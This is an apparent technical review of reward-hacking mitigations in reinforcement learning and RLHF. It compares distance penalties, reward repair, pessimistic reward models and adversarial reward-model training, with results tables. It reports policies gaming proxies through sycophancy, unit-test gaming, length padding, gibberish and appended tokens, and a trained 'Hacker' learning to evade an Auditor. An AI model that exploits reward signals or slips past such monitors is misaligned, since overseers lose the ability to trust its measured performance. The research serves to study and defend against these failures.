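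- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.
- In language-model training, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters optimizes a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion provides the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

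| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | same as actions |
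| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| *Base policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| *Trained on true reward* | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

Every policy trained without a penalty did far worse than the base policy. The case for constraining states is strongest in glucose control, where penalties on actions alone brought no improvement over the base policy, but a chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. In traffic control, penalties on actions alone worked nearly as well as those on both states and actions, and a chi-squared penalty on states alone hardly helped.

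Chi-squared has a smaller and less consistent advantage over KL. It did much better in the gridworld, but KL on states gave the best result in the pandemic simulation. For the language model, GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies with the starting policy, and the median win rate was 52.8 percent with chi-squared and 51.5 percent with KL. The main difference was that KL was less reliable, with one of its five runs ending at a win rate of 12 percent.

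These are best-case results, because the researchers chose each penalty's coefficient using the true reward, which developers can't normally measure. Other coefficients sometimes did much worse. When the chi-squared penalty on states and actions was set to a quarter of its best coefficient in traffic control, the true reward was −54, almost as bad as with no penalty. In glucose control, five times the best coefficient gave −113, well below the base policy. An exact optimizer would have stayed at the base policy under such a large penalty, so the low reward must have come from a failure in training.

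In all four environments other than language-model training, the chi-squared penalty worked best with a coefficient of 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, which might help with tuning. The theorem's formula gives this value when $r$ is about 0.98, so for less closely correlated proxies it gives a stronger penalty than the one that worked best.

### When actions and states coincide

When a language model writes a single response, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. The policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives, so the density ratio for the prompt and response together equals the ratio for the response given the prompt. A penalty on actions is therefore identical to a penalty on occupancy measures.

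The KL penalties are also equal if each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token.

In most other environments, several routes lead to the same state. The summed divergence of the actions is then at least as large as the divergence of the occupancy measures, and it can be larger because it also counts new routes to familiar states. A penalty on actions that is large enough to stop harmful drift can therefore block harmless improvements too.

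Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on occupancy measures to differ from penalties on actions for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. With KL penalties, that depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the whole transcript, only one history leads to it, so the two penalties are equivalent. This holds even when users or tools reply randomly, because the probabilities of their replies are the same under both policies and cancel in the density ratio. For a coding agent, the two would differ only if developers defined the state more narrowly, for example as the current contents of the code repository.

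### What the base policy must provide

A penalty for leaving the base policy's usual states works best if good behavior is already fairly common in those states. These experiments used reasonable base policies, such as imitations of human drivers, a tuned insulin controller and real governments' pandemic strategies. Even so, the best penalty in the pandemic simulation closed only about a fifth of the gap to the policy trained on the true reward.

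If good behavior requires a large change, there may be no suitable coefficient $\lambda$. Suppose the base policy has a proxy return of 10, a truly good policy has a return of 12 at distance 1 from the base policy, and an exploiting policy has a return of 20 at distance 2. The good policy beats the base policy only if $\lambda$ is below 2, but beats the exploiting policy only if $\lambda$ is above 8. If the exploiting policy were at distance 6 instead, any $\lambda$ between 1.6 and 2 would work.

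Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for such a coefficient in ten runs of each of four gridworlds. They used two ways of turning learned action values into policies and tried both KL and chi-squared penalties. With one kind of policy, a suitable coefficient existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three. With the other kind, it existed in at most 60 percent of runs. The test compared three fixed policies and did not train any with the penalty, so it doesn't rule out a penalized policy between them that improves on the base policy.

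### Repairing the reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that developers must correct the proxy itself when the base policy is weak. A strong penalty for departing from that policy holds the agent to poor behavior, and a weak penalty lets it exploit the proxy.

The method keeps the human-written proxy and adds a learned correction to it. Each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories (complete records of what the agent did) and the base policy's. It then fits the correction to all the preferences collected so far, with two restraints. If the original proxy ranks a pair correctly, the correction should stay near zero on both trajectories. If the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the correction should lower the worse trajectory's reward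 rather than raise the better one's.

In the gridworld, it matters which behavior's reward the correction changes. The base policy waters only a few of the tomatoes, but people would still prefer this to standing in the sprinkler. Ordinary preference learning raises the reward for whatever the base policy does, so the new policy copies it and ignores the other tomatoes. If the correction instead lowers the reward for standing in the sprinkler, the agent can still look for something better than the base policy.

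Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the same four environments, leaving out language-model training and making the gridworld harder. Some base policies imitated only a handful of demonstrations. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the base policy in every environment. These policies also outperformed those trained with the best occupancy penalty, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose that penalty. Results changed little when a randomly initialized policy replaced the base policy, so the base policy doesn't have to perform well as long as it provides a useful contrast. The method failed in the gridworld when a random network replaced the human-written proxy.

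Unlike a distance penalty, repair requires preference feedback. Each round used 361 preferences in the gridworld and in traffic control, 1,521 in glucose control and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation. The researchers simulated all the preferences from the true reward. Real people would have to compare long records of traffic or lockdown decisions, and might judge them less reliably. In the gridworld, the method still worked with slightly noisier preferences but did worse when the noise doubled.

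The paper also proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the base policy, so it is not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. The proof assumes noiseless preferences, which the experiments did not have. The result also doesn't guarantee the best policy, because once the trained policy beats the base policy and the proxy ranks the two correctly, further comparisons do little to change the reward.

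A repaired reward can still fail under further optimization. When the researchers trained new policies on the final repaired rewards for more steps than the repair used, performance held up or improved in traffic control and the pandemic simulation but eventually deteriorated in glucose control. They therefore recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used.

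## Pessimistic reward learning in place of a KL penalty

Repairing a reward model by collecting new preference comparisons is expensive. Pessimistic reward learning uses only existing comparisons, and trains the reward model to give low scores wherever those comparisons don't support high ones. If this works well enough, a policy can move far from the reference policy without exploiting the reward model, and developers can drop the KL penalty.

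A distance penalty is a crude form of pessimism. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) finds that algorithms that penalize a policy for distance from the data are a special case of algorithms that penalize it for uncertainty about its value. Both kinds of penalty reduce overestimates but add underestimates. However, a distance penalty treats two equally unusual responses alike, even if the data show that one is good but not whether the other is.

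### Lowering the scores that the data don't support

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and comparisons from the preference data.
2. For each prompt, sample 64 responses from the starting model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
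3. Sample one more response from the reference policy, which is the same model with less randomness in its output.
4. Subtract the reference response's score from the top response's score, and add $w$ times the reward model's prediction loss on the comparisons.
5. Adjust the reward model to reduce this total.

PPO then trains a policy on the finished reward model without a KL penalty. In symbols, PET looks for the reward model that solves

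$$\min_r\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}[r(x, y_{\text{top}})] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, y_{\text{ref}})] + w\,L(r)\Big\},$$

where $L(r)$ is the prediction loss and $w$ is 10 in the experiments. If the comparisons have no bearing on the top response, its score can fall without making any prediction worse, and it keeps falling until another response takes first place. If the comparisons support the high score, lowering it increases the prediction loss, which limits how far it falls. Subtracting the reference response's score stops the reward model from reducing the total by lowering every score equally.

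Methods of this kind usually train a policy and a reward model against each other, which can be unstable. PET avoids training a policy at this stage by using best-of-n, which picks the response with the highest score out of 64. No other way of choosing among those responses can score higher under the current reward model, so the reward model always trains against the strongest policy of this type.

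### Results with and without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared their summaries with human-written ones. The starting model won 25.6 percent of these comparisons, and the PPO policies did as follows:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
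| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model became much worse than the starting model. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward model also moved far from the starting model, but its summaries were good, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself.

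In this experiment, the pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty did only slightly better than the ordinary reward model with one, with average win rates of 41.4 and 40.5 percent over two runs. The advantage was clearer when the judge compared the two kinds of policy directly, with the pessimistic one winning 57.2 percent of the time. Against DPO, it was about even, winning 51.2 percent of the time.

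Xu and colleagues cite the third row as evidence that a KL penalty rules out good policies. However, they list only one penalty coefficient, 0.05, in their training settings, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm or none.

The pessimistic reward model also did better in best-of-n. With 16 to 128 candidates, its choices won 37 to 39 percent of comparisons with human summaries, compared with 28 to 34 percent for the ordinary model's choices. The ordinary model's win rate was highest with 128 candidates, so overoptimization had not set in. The extra training therefore seems to have improved the ranking of fairly typical responses, not only extreme ones.

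In a second task, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the classifier that had labeled the preference data served as the true reward. The first run scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO. The two runs averaged 96.1, so the second must have scored about 93.9, which is below DPO.

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward model does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The theorem doesn't apply to PPO, so the most striking result, from PPO without a KL penalty, has no theoretical guarantee. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats from the model it samples from, while the unpenalized PPO policy reached 114. PET also has little chance to lower the score of a very rare exploit, because a one-in-a-million response turns up among 64 samples for only about one prompt in 16,000. PPO can make such a response common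 once it has found it. The successful run lasted a single pass through the data, and longer training might have found exploits that PET missed.

### Choosing a policy against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, had earlier proposed a similar objective that keeps the KL penalty. It judges each policy by the reward model that makes it look worst while still fitting the data reasonably well:

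$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy that the data cover well, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. A reward model that fits the data badly has a large $L(r)$, so it rarely attains the minimum.

Solving this directly would require a new search for the worst reward model at every change to the policy. Liu and colleagues turn it into an ordinary training loss in three steps. First, they swap the order, so that the minimum over reward models comes outside and the maximum over policies inside. The inner problem is then the standard KL-penalized objective for a fixed reward, whose best value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, averaged over prompts. This leaves

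$$\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big] + L(r)\Big\}.$$

Finally, they write the reward in terms of its own optimal policy $\pi_r$, as DPO does. Since $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$, the bracket becomes $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $L(r)$ becomes the DPO loss. Dropping a constant gives

$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

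The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline policy. If those responses are the preferred responses in the data, the method is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

An example with three responses shows what the extra loss does. The data contain a single comparison, in which A beat B:

| Response | True reward | Starting policy | One DPO solution | With the supervised loss |
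|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 0.5 | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 10% | 50% | 0% |

DPO's loss is minimized whenever B has zero probability and A has nonzero probability, so it doesn't determine how much probability goes to C. In the solution shown, the average true reward falls from 0.675 to 0.5. The supervised loss removes this ambiguity by pushing A's probability up to 1. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that the same problem can arise in larger datasets. If every response appears in only one comparison and the model is flexible enough, some optimal DPO policies put almost all their probability on responses outside the data. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

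The supervised loss is also a distance penalty, since apart from a constant it equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the usual KL penalty with the policies in the opposite order. As with the imitation models that Cohen and colleagues criticized, training penalizes the policy heavily for making the baseline's responses unlikely but only lightly for adding new ones. The derivation therefore uses one KL penalty to justify another, and the combination can still allow rare exploits.

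In tests with models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to DPO's in 56 percent of comparisons for one model and 54 percent for another. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the sampling error is about 4 points and neither result clearly differs from an even split. The method also scored slightly higher on two chat benchmarks. During training it kept the preferred responses much more likely than DPO did, but the added loss directly increases that likelihood, so this is weak evidence of better quality. In Xu and colleagues' summarization test, adding the supervised loss lowered DPO's average win rate from 37.5 to 33.6 percent.

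### Why the order of the two choices matters

The guarantee for the original objective depends only on how well the data cover the policy that developers hope to match, and requires no special structure in the class of reward models. The guarantee for the practical method also requires the swap in the first step to be valid. Liu and colleagues prove this when, roughly speaking, the class of reward models is convex, meaning that the average of any two models in the class is also in the class. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't meet this condition. Averaging the outputs of two neural networks generally gives a function that no single network of the same size computes exactly.

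Their counterexample reuses the reliable response and the two rare ones from their comparison of DPO and χPO. The class contains two reward models, which differ only in which rare response is the good one. With a probability of at least 6 percent, neither rare response appears in the data, and both models then fit it equally well.

The original objective chooses the policy first and then the worst reward model for that policy. Choosing either rare response risks a reward of 0, while the reliable response earns 0.5 under both reward models, so the best policy chooses the reliable one. If the reward model is chosen first, the two reward models are tied, because the best policy for each can earn about 1 under that model. Training may settle on the wrong reward model, and the policy optimized for it then chooses the bad response with high probability. The supervised loss can't break the tie,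 because the two resulting policies give the baseline's responses the same average log-probability.

Adding the average of the two reward models to the class would solve the problem. The average scores both rare responses 0.5, so no policy can score more than 0.5 under it, and this model attains the minimum. The KL penalty then favors the reliable response, which also scores 0.5 and is a thousand times as common.

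This is why, in the two-prompt version of the example, DPO still improves slowly as the amount of data grows, even with the supervised loss added. χPO avoids the problem because its guarantee doesn't involve the swap.

Xu and colleagues' theorem appears to have the same gap. PET also has an outer minimization over reward models and an inner choice of policy. The proof assumes that the resulting reward model is the worst one for the final policy, but that requires a further condition, which the theorem doesn't include.

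### How far the objection reaches

The counterexample disproves the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the method fails on real language models. A class of two reward models is about as far from convex as possible, but a large network might come close to representing the average of two others. Liu and colleagues' formal condition is also weaker than convexity. It requires only that, for any two reward models and any weighting of them, the class contains a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average for every policy. It is an open question how closely real reward models meet this condition, and a guarantee that held approximately might still be useful.

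Later methods have mostly kept the condition or avoided the swap. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which also trains against pessimistic rewards, imposes similar regularity conditions on its reward class to exchange the minimum and the maximum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) avoids the swap by taking the worst case as a minimum over a few trained policies. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one policy on each with a cautious version of DPO, and weights each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt.

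Their method also doesn't require developers to know, even roughly, the distribution that produced the responses, whereas the other guarantees do. Developers often don't know it. For example, UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains responses from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. But the method still uses a KL penalty, and Barla and colleagues prove its guarantee only for a finite table of prompts and responses, with no generalization from one to another, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to language models.

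### Whether a KL penalty is still needed

Most pessimistic methods still include a KL term. Liu and colleagues' method has two. Fisch and colleagues fit a policy to explicit reward models and optimize its worst-case improvement over a family of them, which is equivalent to adding another KL term to the training loss. Hahami and colleagues derive their pessimistic score from the KL-penalized objective itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n by subtracting a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, which has nearly the same effect as a distance penalty. PET is the exception, but the reference policy still supplies its candidate responses and its standard for comparison during reward model training.

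*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a theoretical argument in the opposite direction, that a KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary. It proves that optimizing the best-guess reward under a KL penalty needs about as much data as pessimistic methods do, because the penalty keeps the density ratio of every possible optimal policy within a fixed limit. But that limit can be enormous, as the comparison with χPO showed. The theorem also measures success by reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy that misses a large improvement far from the reference policy can still count as nearly optimal.

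Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking when they later trained the policies online. They compared only three settings. Their proposed explanation depends on the starting policies differing in entropy, but the entropies were nearly equal. They measured hacking as the gap between proxy and true reward, which was negative most of the time.

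### Gaps in the data and errors in the data

Pessimistic training can correct a score only if the comparisons allow a lower one. A small calculation with PET's loss shows where the line falls. Suppose that the top-scoring response always has some feature, such as list formatting, that the reference response never has it, and that the feature adds $d$ to the score. Let $q$ be the share of comparisons between a response with the feature and one without it, and let $p$ be how often annotators prefer the one with it. An ordinary reward model learns $\sigma(d) = p$. With $w = 10$, the pessimistic model learns

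$$\sigma(d) = p - \frac{1}{10\,q},$$

or $d = 0$ if the right side is below one half. At that point the feature no longer decides which response comes first, so there is no further pressure to lower its score.

| Comparisons that test the feature | Annotators prefer it | Ordinary lead | Pessimistic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no data | 3, by chance | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | 2.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 0 |
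| 50% | 90% | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Pessimism works best in the first row, a case of extremal Goodhart in which a reward model has extrapolated beyond its data to a high score that no comparison supports. Pessimism also helps with regressional Goodhart when a score rests on a few comparisons that happened to go one way. The second row shows the drawback, since the feature loses its whole lead even if it does improve responses.

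PET may correct some errors that ensembles miss because all their members share them. It directly lowers the scores of top responses in ways that barely worsen the reward model's fit to the preference data, so it doesn't depend on reward models disagreeing by chance. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so a reward model that stopped favoring lists would probably predict the comparisons almost as well. Xu and colleagues measured only overall quality, so their results don't show whether PET corrects such errors.

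Pessimism can't fix the case in the last row. The comparisons strongly support the feature, so pessimism reduces its lead but doesn't eliminate it. The calculation is the same whether the feature makes responses better or merely impressed the annotators. When annotators are wrong, every reward model that fits their choices well contains the error, including the most pessimistic one. Much of causal Goodhart happens this way.

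Fisch and colleagues found that their pessimistic method did much better than DPO on biased preference data and about as well on unbiased data. But the method uses a family of reward models, and at least one of them must be a reasonable guide to what people prefer. It can correct a bias only if some model in the family doesn't share it, and the biased comparisons alone can't show which model that is.

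Many errors combine a gap in the comparison data with a mistake, as in the summaries that copied too much of the original post. A pessimistic reward model could lower the scores for extreme copying, where comparisons are scarce, but would still reward moderate copying. Without a KL penalty, even a small remaining error in the scores matters. If lists and prose were equally good but the reward model still scored lists 0.1 higher, an exact optimizer would write every answer as a list. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the same difference would multiply the odds of a list by only 2.7.

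## Adversarial training of reward models

PET lowers the score of the best response out of 64, so it seldom encounters a one-in-a-million exploit. In adversarial training, developers search harder by training a separate policy to find responses that the reward model overrates. They then retrain the reward model with those responses as examples of bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues' version, Adv-RM, requires no new human labels.

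### Searching for overrated responses

Adv-RM needs some way to tell whether a high-scoring response is bad, and it uses a second reward model for this. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second one, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy starts as a copy of an ordinary chat model and learns to maximize

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

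The threshold $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of the chat model's own responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12.

Three made-up responses show why the formula needs both the large weight and the threshold. Here $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0:

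| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - R_2$ | $R_1 - 10R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Only the first model likes it | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Neither model likes it | −5 | −5 | 0 | 45 |

With equal weights, the policy would prefer the first response, which may simply be good. The large weight on $R_2$ makes it favor the second. Without the threshold, the third response would get the highest reward, but the first model already gives it a low score, so it doesn't reveal a flaw. In a test on training prompts, the full method succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent with equal weights and 0 percent without the threshold.

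The complete loop has five steps:

1. Train the attacking policy and collect the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep those that score above the threshold and on which the models' disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that has an above-average $R_1$ score, and label the ordinary response as preferred.
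4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded and the researchers stopped. The whole process, including the final policy training, took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack with a gold model. An attack met their standard criterion if the reward model preferred the attacking response to another response and the gold model had the opposite preference. The strict criterion required a reward model score above the average for ordinary responses and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below it. These are the success rates on test prompts:

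| Attack | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, continued well past its peak | 7.6% | 1.3% |

The policy in the last row was trained on the reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So Adv-RM mostly found flaws that ordinary training had not yet exposed.

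The researchers also attacked three large public reward models. According to human judges, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 percent against NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79 percent against its 340-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 24 percent with these judges. Language models were less consistent as judges. One counted only 24 percent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, perhaps because the responses fooled it too.

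Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model tolerated gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the 340-billion-parameter model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. These look like cases of extremal Goodhart, since people rarely compare such answers and each reward model extrapolates differently.

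### Disagreement and quality

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how strongly disagreement between two reward models correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy, so greater disagreement predicted a lower gold score much more strongly on the adversarial responses.

The researchers conclude that disagreement is useful for finding bad examples, but that penalizing it throughout policy training may mostly add noise. This agrees with Gleave and Irving's finding that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Penalizing disagreement only above a high threshold might avoid this problem. Adv-RM's filter uses such a threshold, but the paper doesn't test a penalty with one.

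However, a correlation near zero doesn't show that uncertainty penalties are useless. In the earlier example where half of all responses had much noisier scores, noise was unrelated to quality, so their correlation was zero. But among responses with the same high score, the noisier ones were worse on average, so penalizing noise would still have led to choosing better responses. A penalty on disagreement can help if disagreement predicts lower quality among responses with the same high score, and a correlation across all ordinary responses doesn't measure that.

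The correlation of −0.70 also depends on how the attack works. The attacking policy keeps $R_1$ above a threshold while lowering $R_2$, so most of the variation in disagreement probably comes from $R_2$. The strong correlation would then mainly show that $R_2$ scored these responses correctly.

### Effects on later training

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether the method helps policy training by retraining reward models with 8 billion parameters rather than the large public ones. With real preference data, policies trained on the new reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF.

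In the gold-model experiments, ordinary training reached its best gold score after about 50 steps. The adversarially trained reward models raised that best score only slightly, and mostly prevented the later decline. They would therefore help developers most when they can't measure true quality well enough to stop training at the right point. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, which also suggests that accuracy on fixed comparisons is a poor predictor of how well a reward model withstands optimization.

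Adding far more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to each other. Training on mismatched response pairs, a simpler method, was strongly competitive but gave less stable results.

It isn't obvious why such strange examples help, since policies in ordinary training rarely produced anything like them. The examples may teach the reward model to give lower scores to unusual text in general, in which case adversarial training would work somewhat like a support constraint.

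*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that policies tended to drift less from the reference policy when their reward models had been adversarially trained. With one penalty setting, a language-model judge preferred such a policy to the starting model in 57.7 percent of comparisons and the starting model in 37.3 percent. The starting model had no RLHF, so an ordinary reward model would probably have produced part of this gain.

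### Flaws that both models share

Adv-RM can find a flaw only if the second reward model doesn't share it. Suppose list formatting raises both models' scores by 2. With $\lambda = 10$, using a list changes the attacking policy's reward by $2 - 20 = -18$, so the policy learns to avoid lists. The retrained reward model would probably still overrate them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their gold-model experiments, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors.

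The method can also mislabel good responses. If the second model underrates an unusual but good answer, Adv-RM adds that answer to the data as a bad example. This was rare in the gold-model experiments, where 99 percent of the attacks on training prompts met the standard criterion. But human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model. At that rate, about 200 of the 1,000 added pairs would have doubtful labels.

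### Auditing the reward during training

Beigi and colleagues tested Adv-RM on exploits that look more like ordinary good answers, and compared it with their own method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, which trains two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a policy trained to find high-scoring exploits. The Auditor is a small classifier that estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good, using the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than the final score. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor classifies its responses as genuine, so it learns to find exploits that are harder to detect.

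The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but not every high-scoring response from the Hacker is one. Beigi and colleagues therefore give each of these responses a suspicion score,

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the Hacker response's reward minus the reward of the response people preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures how closely the change in the reward model's activations from the rejected response to the Hacker response matches the direction of the change from the rejected response to the preferred one. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, then $G$ is 2. The suspicion score is then 0.2 if $C = 0.9$ and 1.6 if $C = 0.2$. The Auditor trains on the more suspicious responses as examples of exploits.

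When the final policy trains, it receives the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, responses with these estimates would keep 79 percent and 4 percent of their reward. The formula assumes that rewards are positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would make an exploit more attractive.

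The main experiments measured three kinds of exploitation: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), gaming unit tests, and writing overly long responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Test gaming | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 261 |
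| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% | 219 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

Adv-RM did only slightly better than an ordinary ensemble. Beigi and colleagues attribute its weakness here to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses worked better than Adv-RM, and auditing worked better still. Auditing also kept the helpfulness score nearly as high as with PPO alone (78.6 versus 79.2), whereas adding a KL penalty to PPO reduced it to 70.1.

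Part of the advantage may come from outside information, because the researchers checked the Auditor's examples of good responses against known correct results for each task. They argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every response during training. But the Auditor stays fixed while the final policy trains, so that policy could learn to get around it too.

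An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit may also miss others. One trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well but did little better than chance at detecting test gaming. With this Auditor, test gaming still fell from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, but in the main experiments a KL penalty alone reduced it to 47.9 percent for one model. Beigi and colleagues note that their method may not correct failures caused by flaws in the preference data.

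### Resistance to different attacks

Adv-RM stops when its own attack no longer works, but a stronger or different search could still find flaws. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extended the search beyond natural language and found text that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers in 97.6 to 100 percent of cases. Random text never scored above those answers.

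*Reward Under Attack* shows how much the choice of attack matters for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the finished response. The researchers first searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition math problems. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small policy on two of the reward models. The table shows the average score of flawed solutions to new problems without and with the added tokens, followed by the training results:

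| Process reward model | Without tokens | With tokens | Reward after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 | above 0.8 | at most 4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.38 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

The token search used only eight solutions for optimization and eight for testing. The Qwen model looked the most robust of the three on that test. But reinforcement learning against it reached the maximum reward within 100 steps, with a policy that always wrote a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model detects errors, and the reward is the lowest score of any step, so a response that makes no mathematical claims gets the maximum reward because it contains no errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' news summaries became shorter and less specific for a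 similar reason.

The smaller Skywork model instead rewarded elaborate but flawed reasoning. Training raised the average score it gave on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. The rest may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

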